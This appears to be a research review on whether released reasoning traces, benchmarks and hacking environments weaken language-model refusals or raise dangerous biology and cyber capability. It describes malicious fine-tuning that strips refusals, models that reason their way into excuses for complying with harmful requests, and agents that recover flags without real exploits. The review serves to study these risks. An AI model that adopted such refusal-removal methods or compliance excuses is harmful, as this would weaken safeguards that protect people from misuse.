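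Excuses account for only some of the harmful answers. GPT-5 found them behind 20–60% of these answers, depending on the model. Its precision and recall were about 93% against the authors' own labels on 250 traces.

The proposed explanation is that reasoning training makes a model more compliant in general, and that an excuse then makes a particular request register as less harmful. A compliance score measures the first effect, using the difference between the model's internal activity when instructed to comply and when instructed to refuse. A similarly built score measures perceived harmfulness. On the StrongREJECT prompts, the compliance score was strongly negative for the starting model and strongly positive for s1.1-7B.

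Two further experiments tested cause and effect. In the 102 cases, the first experiment stopped the model at a sentence containing an excuse and had it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone, leaving the earlier reasoning unchanged. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The replacements barely changed either (−0.2 and +0.1). The more the second experiment artificially raised perceived harmfulness just after an excuse, the more often the model refused.

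This is good causal evidence about what happens within a trace, but it comes mainly from one model and from cases that already contained an excuse. The rewriting experiment compared internal scores without checking whether the final answers changed. The evidence also does not explain why training on mathematics would make a model produce excuses.

### Which part of the training data matters

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) comes closest to an answer by comparing two versions of a dataset of 20,000 mathematics problems. Both had the same questions and final step-by-step solutions, but only one included the long exploratory reasoning that preceded the solutions. The researchers trained three models on each version and tested them on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful prompts from Qi's group. Attack success rose substantially in all three models after training with the exploratory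 reasoning, and much less after training without it. Excuses appeared in 6.3% of responses before training, 31.0% after training on the solutions alone and 67.3% after training on the solutions with the exploratory reasoning.

The team suggests that long reasoning traces teach a model to keep looking for a way past any obstacle, including its own refusals. This is plausible, but the experiment started from models without the later training that gives chat models most of their refusals, so the size of the effect may be different in chat models.

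*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported much smaller effects. Across eight open-weight models, fine-tuning on three mathematics datasets raised the share of harmful responses by an average of 0.94, 0.96 and 4.96 percentage points, though some models became safer. The dataset that needed the most reasoning produced the largest average rise. To check whether reasoning was responsible, the team kept the same material but changed the task to copying text. The share of harmful responses rose by 5.27 points when the task required reasoning but hardly changed (−0.05 points) when it required copying. The pattern was the same with logic and commonsense datasets, which is the closest any of these studies comes to testing puzzles on their own.

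Yan and colleagues also found that the quality of the reasoning mattered. They had a model remove careless habits from the traces, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess. Training on the cleaned traces reduced harmful responses in five of the eight models. Training on traces of similar length that contained those habits increased harmful responses in all eight, so length alone doesn't explain the damage. Cleaning the traces is not a dependable fix, because harmful responses from Mixtral-8x7B still rose by 29 points.

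Fine-tuning can weaken refusals somewhat even without long reasoning traces. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially weakened refusals in two models, though less than harmful data did. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used general instruction data and saw much the same internal change as Yong and Bach, with models still distinguishing harmful requests but complying more. Greater compliance therefore seems to be a common result of fine-tuning, and reasoning models also write excuses for complying.

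Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that ordinary harmless data causes a comparatively modest loss of safety, but that the loss becomes serious when training teaches a model to answer harmless requests it previously refused. If so, mathematics and logic puzzles should pose little danger, because models don't normally refuse them. That is hard to reconcile with what happened to s1.1.

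The effect also depends on the starting model. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 10,000 reasoning traces. The share of HEx-PHI prompts that a model fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the seven-billion-parameter version. The team counts the effect as present only if safety falls while reasoning holds steady or improves, so a model whose reasoning gets worse counts as a negative even if it refuses fewer harmful requests. By this definition, the effect did not appear in either of two runs on the 14-billion-parameter version, or in Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B. Gemma's safety results were mixed, while Ministral did not become more harmful on HEx-PHI. Most experiments on this question use Qwen models, so their results may not hold for other families.

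### Reinforcement learning

Someone who downloads a puzzle generator and its verifier would probably use them for reinforcement learning, which seems to weaken refusals less than training on reasoning traces does. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared six models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, and two trained on traces (s1.1-32B and OpenThinker-32B), with their starting models. Across five sets of harmful prompts, the rate of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after training on traces.

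They also offer a theoretical reason. If β is the weight of the penalty that keeps a model close to its reference copy, the ideal solution multiplies the old probability of each possible line of response, r, by a factor that depends only on its reward g(r):

new probability of r ∝ old probability of r × exp(g(r)/β).

Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time. A puzzle checker gives no reward for refusing or complying, so g = 0 for both responses, both factors equal 1, and the refusal rate stays at 95%. This assumes that training reaches the ideal solution separately for every prompt. But a real model uses the same parameters for puzzles and harmful requests, so training on puzzles can change how it responds to harmful requests, and only experiments can show by how much.

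The six models also varied around this average. Two started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the largest prompt set. It had few refusals that training could weaken, and the rate fell to 52.6% in one case and 38.0% in the other. The models that started as chat models with low rates of harmful answers are more informative. Two versions of the seven-billion-parameter model rose from 14.3% to 14.9% and 17.1%, and the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. The last increase is too large to be sampling error, but it is far smaller than the rise to 50.3% when the same model was trained on s1.1's traces.

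Yong and Bach's results seem to contradict this, since they describe two of their badly affected models as trained only with reinforcement learning. But one of these, Nvidia's Nemotron, started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the earlier imitation training may have weakened its refusals. Only UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL is left as evidence that reinforcement learning alone can have such a large effect.

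Reinforcement learning may still change other behavior. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) audited reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their most striking result, a fall in the safety score from 80% to 20%, came from distilled models. In models trained by reinforcement learning, a measure of toxic language rose from 17.7% to 31.4%, compared with 41.9% after imitation. Refusals of harmless ethics questions rose from 0.5% to 15.8%, compared with 82.7% after imitation.

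### What publishers reported about safety

Developers of open reasoning models do not always test for these changes. Kini and colleagues found no safety evaluation in the reports on the open reasoning models s1, s1.1 and DeepScaleR. DeepSeek did evaluate the safety of its distilled models.

*OpenThoughts* (2025), from a project that publishes reasoning datasets and the OpenThinker models trained on them, reports a safety test in an appendix. The test uses 400 harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark and counts only answers given the maximum harmfulness score of 5. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave such answers to 14.5% of the prompts. Three successive generations of OpenThinker-7B gave them to 36.8%, 42.8% and 55.5%, so harmfulness rose as reasoning improved. The project used no safety data for the latest model, and the paper recommends adding some. These results strongly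 support Yong and Bach because the threshold is much stricter than theirs and the project had no incentive to make its own models look bad.

Four of the studies include Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a starting model, which makes it easier to see how much the results vary. The changes are only roughly comparable because the studies use different prompts and thresholds.

| Study | Training | What counted as harmful | Before | After |
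|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and Bach | Imitation of 1,000 traces (s1.1-7B) | StrongREJECT answer scoring at least 2 out of 5 | Under 5% | 80.2% |
| *OpenThoughts* | Imitation of traces (OpenThinker3-7B) | HarmBench answer scoring 5 out of 5 | 14.5% | 55.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Imitation of 10,000 traces | HEx-PHI answer judged to fulfill the request | 13.3% | 25.3% |
| Cho and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | Answer to the largest prompt set that a classifier judged harmful | 14.3% | 17.1% |

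All four studies used a language model to judge the answers. Some other studies search for stock refusal phrases instead. According to *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), this method undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models because their style varies.

### Adding safety examples

Yong and Bach found a remedy that needs little data. They added 50 examples from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 in which a model reasons about safety with reference to published usage policies, to s1.1's 1,000 training examples and retrained the same starting model. Attack success on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and scores in science and mathematics held up. For a Llama model, attack success fell from 81.7% to 8.1%.

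About 37% of the new model's safe responses still had an excuse in the reasoning, but the model refused anyway. Protection was weaker against prompts written to get around refusals. On one collection of these prompts, attack success fell from 90.7% to 19.7%. For the Llama model, using all 1,000 safety examples worked little better than using 50, so the authors think safety data also needs to include such prompts.

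Other attempts to make reasoning models safer have had worse side effects. In *Safety Tax* (2025), reasoning training raised a 32-billion-parameter model's harmful score from 16.7 to 60.4. Safety training afterward lowered it by 59.6 or 29.1 points, depending on the data, but made the model worse at reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that safety examples written by a stronger model, including those in STAR-1, frequently degrade reasoning. It also reports that training on bare refusals made one very small model refuse 83.6% of harmless prompts. Mixing in a few safety examples from the start, as Yong and Bach did, may avoid these problems, but their four main benchmarks don't measure excessive refusal, so the evidence on that point is incomplete.

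Anyone publishing reasoning traces or a training recipe could reasonably test refusals before and after training, as OpenThoughts did, and include safety examples in the default mixture. Fifty examples would add only 5% to a dataset the size of s1.1's, though larger datasets might need more. Publishers of training scripts could also add the penalty that Zhu and colleagues apply when the model's internal activity drifts away from refusal. It restored safety in their two affected Qwen models without any safety examples in the training data.

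These safeguards protect people who follow a training recipe in good faith and wouldn't think to check the resulting model, but they don't stop someone who wants a model that complies with harmful requests, because that person has no reason to keep them.

### What a lost refusal adds to risk

A refusal rate measures how often a model declines to answer, but a model that answers may still be unable to help. For example, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could comply with every request in StrongREJECT and get most of the difficult ones wrong. The judges in these experiments rated how specific or harmful an answer looked. Nobody tested whether the instructions worked or compared people who had them with people who had only a search engine, so the experiments do not measure uplift.

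The marginal risk may also be small, because people can deliberately remove refusals from open-weight models, and uncensored versions already circulate. *HarmThoughts* (2026) observes that many open-weight reasoning models, including OpenThinker-7B, comply with harmful requests without modification. Someone who can download one of these models gains very little from a set of mathematics traces.

The added risk is probably greater where nobody intends harm. A company might fine-tune a chat model on public traces to improve its mathematics, test only the mathematics, and offer the model to customers who would never have modified one themselves. Closed models with a fine-tuning service are another concern. Outsiders cannot edit the weights directly, but they could submit harmless traces for fine-tuning, and these would pass a filter for toxic data. The experiments on reasoning data described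 here all used open-weight models, so they do not show how much fine-tuning through such a service would weaken a closed model's refusals.

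## Experiments on whether released benchmarks and environments raise dangerous capability

A model that no longer refuses harmful requests is dangerous only if it can give useful help. Researchers have tested whether released benchmarks and environments make that help more useful. They train an open-weight model on material from a hazardous field, as an attacker might, and compare its scores before and after. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025, and found some gains in biology and almost none in hacking. Also in 2025, a team from Amazon and Monash University trained smaller models on public hacking exercises and reported much larger gains.

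### OpenAI's simulated attacker

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the procedure malicious fine-tuning. They simulate an attacker who understands machine learning, has good reinforcement learning infrastructure and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars, and can collect data in the hazardous field, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To play this role, the team trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, on OpenAI's own training system, which few real attackers could match.

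The model was first trained with rewards for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero while its general ability held up. Separate training runs then aimed to make the model as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

Much of the biology data came from public benchmarks: the biology questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test; the biology and chemistry questions in WMDP, a proxy test for weapons-related knowledge, which its makers screened before release; the cloning tasks in LAB-Bench; and BioLP-bench, which tests understanding of laboratory protocols. OpenAI added internal datasets, including one on practical know-how built with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, and synthetic data on finding errors in protocols. It also trained the model to use a web browser, because it had found earlier that browsing substantially improved scores on such tests.

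The experiment is therefore a realistic test of public benchmarks as part of an attacker's training data. It can't show how much the benchmarks contributed, because the team reports no run without them. Assembling some of the internal data also took more expertise than a novice would have.

### Biology scores

The fine-tuned model scored higher than the released model on many of the biology tests, mostly because it no longer refused and could browse. The difference was clearest on long questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer and the fine-tuned model passed the approximate expert baseline of 20%. On ProtocolQA, which asks for the mistake in a laboratory protocol, the fine-tuned model stayed below the expert baseline of 54% even though its training data targeted that skill.

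OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed model that it had judged to be below its "High" threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help toward creating a known biological threat. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On four tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average.

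The fine-tuned model generally scored higher than three open-weight rivals, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but on some tests it had little or no lead. On most tests, at least one rival already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss without malicious training. The team didn't give the rivals the same training, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new capability in biology without significantly advancing the frontier.

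### Hacking scores

For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a secret text, the flag. These were of high school, college or unrated difficulty, and the team kept professional challenges for the final test. Another test used five simulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps together. The model had a terminal and a browser, and the team blocked websites that contained solutions.

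The score on professional challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

Removing refusals and browsing the web had helped most in biology, but neither helped much with the hacking tasks. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so it had no refusals to remove. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures happened because the model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools, or gave up on promising approaches too soon, problems that have little to do with security. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in these general skills, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that a few hundred more exercises made little difference.

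They also fine-tuned the model on successful attempts by a precursor of o3, and had it choose among several possible next actions at each step. Neither method gained more than four points. An attacker could simply try again, so the team estimated how far repetition would go. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the share of challenges solved at least once in k attempts is roughly

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

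where α is 1 if the attempts are independent and smaller if they tend to fail for the same reasons. With invented values of p = 10% and α = 0.5, ten attempts would be worth only about 3.2 independent ones and succeed 28% of the time instead of 65%. The team's fitted curve put the number of attempts needed to solve 75% of the professional challenges at 367. That is feasible for someone searching a copy of open-source software for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

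### Limits of the OpenAI study

Most of the limitations that Wallace and colleagues list suggest that a determined attacker could get further than they did. Their training data was small and patchy, with many cryptography challenges but no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws, and their tools were basic. They did not restore the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data, although much harmful capability depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. The tests were mostly harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and some had margins of error of several points. The team also warned that small increments can add up over many releases, so developers need to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

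OpenAI published an outline of the training but kept the fine-tuned weights private. The team judged that the benefit of openness outweighed the little help a general description would give attackers. This seems sensible, but it means outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered OpenAI's response at least partly adequate on all six recommendations it had marked as urgent. Its main remaining complaint was that OpenAI would not disclose its "High" threshold for biology or how it had chosen it, though OpenAI said it had set its biology thresholds in advance. The public can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but must rely on OpenAI's claim that o3 was itself safely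 below that threshold. METR also noted that the study excluded actors with more resources, such as a biology company that retrains the model heavily and then releases the new weights for others to build on.

### Training on public hacking exercises

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes training environments built from 658 public capture-the-flag challenges in an archive that Arizona State University developed for teaching. Setting up one environment by hand can take an expert up to an hour. The team's program uses an open-weight model to write the configuration files and takes half a second on average. 98% of the resulting environments passed automatic checks every time.

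Two open-weight models then attempted the challenges, sometimes with hints from solutions that human players had published online, and solved 274. The team kept at most two successful attempts per challenge, deleted the hints, and fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3 to imitate the resulting 486 attempts. It tested the fine-tuned models on 323 other challenges from three established benchmarks. In the current version of the paper, the 32-billion-parameter model gained the most, rising 9.9 points from 22.0% to 31.9%. Its score rose almost linearly as the team added attempts to the training data.

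*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project by the same researchers, generated training data without working environments. The researchers collected 6,188 write-ups in which players explain how they solved a challenge. One copy of a language model played the hacker. Another, which had the write-up, simulated the computer's responses and offered a small hint when the hacker got stuck. The team kept simulated attempts that ended in the correct flag and used 9,464 of them for training.

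| Starting model | Before training | After CTF-Dojo (486 traces) | After Cyber-Zero (9,464 traces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

Training on almost twenty times as many traces raised the largest model's score by only another 1.5 points, though it raised the smallest model's by another 4.3. Working environments seem to have greatly reduced the amount of data needed without raising the final score. Cyber-Zero also weakens the case for withholding only the environments, since ordinary prose on public websites was enough to produce similar gains.

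The CTF-Dojo team acknowledges that its approach lowers the technical barrier to training capable hacking agents. It still committed to releasing the code, arguing that open research with safeguards is essential for strengthening defenses.

Models can recover flags without exploiting a vulnerability, so flag counts can overstate hacking skill. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined 1,435 attempts by six newer models and found that only 62–87% of the recovered flags, depending on the benchmark, followed a demonstrated exploit. In other cases the model had read an exposed flag, remembered a solution, or worked out the answer without attacking anything. Two of the benchmarks that CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero used had the lowest shares, 62% and 64%. The audit did not cover either project's models, so it can't be used to correct their scores. But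 Milner and colleagues argue that CTF-Dojo's training data has the same weakness, because the team kept traces that reached the right flag without checking how they reached it.

### Why the results differ

Differences in the tests explain part of the gap. After training on CTF-Dojo, the 32-billion-parameter model solved about 32 more of the 323 challenges: 16 at high school level, 11 at university level and 5 at professional level. OpenAI measured improvement only on professional challenges and simulated networks, where easy gains were fewer.

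The scoring method also affects how large a gain appears. CTF-Dojo reports the chance of success on a single attempt, while OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. Suppose training doubles a model's success rate per attempt on a challenge from 25% to 50%. CTF-Dojo's measure would also double, but the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts would only rise from 97% to nearly 100%. OpenAI's measure is reasonable for an attacker who can keep trying, but it conceals gains in reliability.

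The kind of training data probably explains less. CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero trained their models to imitate successful attempts, whereas OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning. OpenAI also tried imitation using traces from a strong model, but it didn't help.

The remaining difference is the starting model. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss at length to use tools and complete long tasks, while the ordinary Qwen3 models apparently had much more of this still to learn. Low initial scores alone don't explain the gains, because CTF-Dojo helped the strongest of the three Qwen3 models most. Earlier training in these skills most likely explains the different results, but nobody has tested this by training gpt-oss on CTF-Dojo's traces or Qwen3 on OpenAI's challenges.

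### The comparison that matters to an attacker

CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero compare each model before and after training. This is the right way to find out whether the data improves a model, but an attacker doesn't have to start from Qwen3-32B. An attacker would care whether the best model they could train is better than the best one they could already use.

By that standard, the gains are very small. DeepSeek-V3-0324, an open-weight model that supplied many of CTF-Dojo's training traces, scored 30.3% on the same tests without extra training, only 1.6 points below the best CTF-Dojo model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model, scored 37.2%. The trained model is smaller and therefore cheaper to run, which could matter to someone who wants to run many copies privately, but it does not give that person abilities that were previously unavailable.

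OpenAI's study comes closer to the choice an attacker faces because it compares a fine-tuned gpt-oss with other available models. A better version would also fine-tune those other models. To measure the marginal risk of the released benchmarks rather than the weights, it would need one training run with the public data and one without.

### Stronger open-weight models in 2026

Open-weight models have improved a great deal since these experiments. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American governments' AI testing institutes report tests of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network without active defenders, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts,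 while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average. In another test, on 41 flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

The gap between open and closed models has also narrowed. Britain's AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did as well on a set of narrow hacking tasks as closed models released four to five months earlier. In 2025 it had measured a lag of six to ten months. Removing refusals may no longer be necessary. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them.

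None of these evaluations included malicious fine-tuning, and no laboratory appears to have published a repeat of OpenAI's experiment on a 2026 model. OpenAI's statement that the best models struggle to carry out complex attacks from start to finish is out of date. Its conclusion that gpt-oss added little to the available open-weight models may well stand, but it concerned the models of mid-2025 and can't be used to judge the risk of releasing a stronger one.

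It is harder to say whether extra training would still make so little difference. A stronger model may have less left to learn from exercises, but reinforcement learning needs occasional successes. The models of 2025 scored zero on OpenAI's simulated networks, so an attacker would have gained almost nothing by training them on such tasks. A model that completes a full attack once in ten attempts has successes to learn from, so a released environment of this kind could now be useful for training.

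### Whether skill at puzzles carries over

None of the experiments so far involved logic puzzles or arithmetic, and nobody appears to have measured whether training on them makes a model better at weapons-related biology or hacking. The available evidence is about transfer to mathematics, general science and other puzzles.

In the Reasoning Gym project, Stojanovski and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on one category of task and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on logic added 13.3 points in the library's "cognition" category and 9.1 on graph problems, but slightly lowered the score on games. These are large effects, but all the tests came from the same library, and some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with its question style.

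*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) provides better evidence that puzzle training transfers to mathematics. The team fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model only on puzzles and tested it on very hard olympiad problems. The share it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. Earlier evidence was less conclusive because one large puzzle project had also trained on mathematics and *Logic-RL* had tested its model on easier contests.

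Gains in science are smaller. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning on science questions alone scored 38.3% on a science test. It scored 39.0% when puzzle training came before the science training and 37.5% when it came after. Logic training made a similarly small difference. Mathematics training had a much larger effect, raising the score by 2.5 points when it came first and lowering it by 12.9 when it came second. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), a model was trained on scientific documents. On tests outside its training data, it improved most on GPQA, a science test, and less in mathematics. These results suggest that training on biology would improve a model's biology more than training on puzzles or logic would.

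Even training in a related field may not help with hacking. Cyber-Zero's starting models included SWE-agent-LM-32B, which other researchers had made by training a Qwen2.5 coding model to repair software. It solved 12.7% of the hacking challenges, while the CTF-Dojo paper reports 23.2% for the coding model without that training. The seven-billion-parameter version solved none. The repair training may have tied the models too closely to one set of tools, since both improved sharply once they were trained on hacking traces. Even then, the larger one solved only 26.3%, slightly less than the 27.9% solved by a Qwen2.5 model of the same size trained on hacking traces without the repair training.

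Logic puzzles in particular also seem unlikely to raise dangerous capability much, because they contain no facts about pathogens or software and don't exercise the skills in using tools and managing time that gpt-oss lacked in OpenAI's hacking tests. Transfer is most plausible in cryptography, which is heavily mathematical and accounts for 228 of CTF-Dojo's 658 challenges. A team could test this directly with few resources by training a model with Reasoning Gym and comparing its scores on WMDP and a hacking benchmark before and after, with a similar training run on unrelated text as a control.

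### When a model lacks the knowledge

The models in these experiments were first trained on a huge body of text (pretraining) that included a great deal about biology and computing. If a developer removes hazardous subjects from that text, an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, and a released dataset may be much more useful to the attacker.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of filtering by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of knowledge related to biological threats, and they showed no measurable loss of general ability.

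The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific papers about the filtered subjects. The filtered models resisted this for the full 10,000 steps of training, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had consistently defeated earlier safeguards. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not much training, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. They suggest that the attacker's main difficulty may instead be finding good data. WMDP and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. If so, a researcher who publishes a high-quality dataset in a hazardous field does the most expensive part of the attacker's work. The team cautions that it is poorly understood how the effort put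 into such a dataset relates to the harm it enables.

Filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a released document might help an attacker even if they did not train the model on it. An additional safeguard prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. The experiments used small models and multiple-choice tests, which leave out most of what a real attack would require.

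Lighter filtering of pretraining data may make little difference. OpenAI cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining by about half, yet the model did roughly as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without the same cut. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that most leading developers use some kind of basic filtering. A released dataset's value to an attacker will therefore depend on how thoroughly the base model's developer filtered its data.

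The effect of a release will also depend on how much similar data is already public. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Fine-tuning a filtered model on a mixture of data restored its performance on viral proteins almost exactly to that of an unfiltered model, although larger models needed more data to recover. Where databases already hold the relevant sequences, another public dataset adds little and filtering offers less protection.

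Developers may find ways to make the effects of filtering last longer. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training that suppresses a subject, which made the subject harder to reteach. So far the evidence comes from tests on ordinary medical knowledge in models with about a billion parameters or fewer. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code for others to study but withheld the documents their filter had removed.

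## What has been observed after artifacts were released

Since DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, most of the visible reuse of open recipes for training reasoning models has been for mathematics and code. The most prominent complaints have come from American companies and officials, who accuse Chinese competitors of copying closed models.

### Open traces after DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 in 2024 but hid its traces from users. DeepSeek showed R1's traces in full, and R1's license allowed anyone to train other models on them. Small trace datasets followed within weeks. The 1,000 traces in s1 came from Gemini, a closed model, and s1.1 replaced them with traces from R1. LIMO, a dataset from early 2025, has 817 examples.

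The OpenThoughts project published larger datasets, first one of 114,000 examples and later one of 1.2 million, called OpenThoughts3. For OpenThoughts3, the project used QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, as the teacher because models learned more from its traces than from those of the much larger R1.

Other researchers soon used these datasets. In *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on small trace sets, including s1, s1.1 and LIMO. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) used OpenThoughts-114k and a set of 17,000 traces to test a way of protecting closed models from copying, so the open data also helped defenders. Nathan Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that the training recipe for Olmo 3,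 a fully open model, includes OpenThoughts data.

### How datasets build on one another

Two studies from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory measured reuse more systematically. Both used language models to work out from papers and documentation which datasets had contributed to which others, and people checked the doubtful cases. *OpenDataArena* (2025) started from 70 highly ranked datasets and traced them to a network of 411, connected by 941 links. NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of mathematics problems with written solutions, had contributed to 13 others. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) started from 83 datasets and found 430 datasets and 971 links.

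The most reused mathematics sources were the benchmarks MATH, which contributed to 19 other datasets, and GSM8K, which contributed to 14. Both include problems intended for training, so much of this reuse is legitimate. But Li and colleagues also found test questions in 19 training datasets. One training set contained 79% of Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level benchmark, and another contained 58%. A third, Caco-1.3M, did not include the benchmark directly but picked up 38% of it from other datasets. People evidently train on published test items, sometimes without knowing it.

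OpenDataArena also provides evidence on whether small releases add up. It trained the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on datasets from different periods. The model's average mathematics score rose from about 35 with data released in 2023 to about 56 with data from the third quarter of 2025. Code datasets did not improve as steadily. Public training data can therefore become much more useful over two years, although the gain here was in a harmless subject.

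Overlap between datasets limits this effect less than one might expect, since only 17 of the 83 datasets Li and colleagues examined had more than 1% redundant material. However, their measure counted only exact matches of both question and answer, so it missed reused questions that had new answers.

These figures provide little evidence about hazardous fields. Mathematics and code made up about 65% of the OpenDataArena collection and science about 14%. Neither study reports how often people reused virology or hacking benchmarks.

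### Uncensored derivatives

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that by March 2026 Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Derivatives can range from compressed copies to heavily retrained models, so this figure doesn't show how many people wanted to remove refusals.

Some makers of uncensored reasoning models have explained why they made them. In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1. The original evaded questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as Taiwan, and Perplexity said it wanted a model that would answer them factually. The same month Cognitive Computations, a group led by the developer Eric Hartford, released a reasoning model in its Dolphin series, trained partly on R1's traces. The group said it wanted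 the people who run a model, rather than the original developer, to decide what it should refuse. Hartford had earlier argued that refusals interfere with legitimate work, such as writing novels with evil characters.

"Uncensored" thus covers quite different changes. A model that discusses Taiwan freely may still refuse to help build a bomb, while one that leaves every restriction to its user might help. People who download a model can also use it for purposes its makers didn't intend. But the existence of these derivatives isn't evidence of harm, and download counts wouldn't show how people used them.

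### Why closed laboratories hide reasoning traces

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally give users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning as reasons for withholding the full trace.

Competitors have a commercial motive to collect a model's traces, because it saves them much of the cost of developing the same skills. Ding and colleagues describe this as a leak of intellectual property.

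There are several safety reasons to hide a model's raw reasoning. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that distilled models often lose their teachers' safety training, so copying can produce a capable model that refuses few requests. OpenAI wanted to avoid training o1 on what to say in its reasoning, so that monitors could see what the model was really considering, but it did not want to show users this unfiltered text. Showing summaries instead can also keep a model from revealing sensitive information it has memorized, such as passwords.

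The risk that copied models will lose their refusals is only a modest reason to hide traces. Anyone can download harmless traces from open models, and training on those can weaken refusals too. Hiding a closed model's traces reduces this danger only if they would make the copy substantially more capable than open traces would. The commercial motive is enough to explain the practice, since a company would want to keep its traces from competitors even if copies always retained their refusals.

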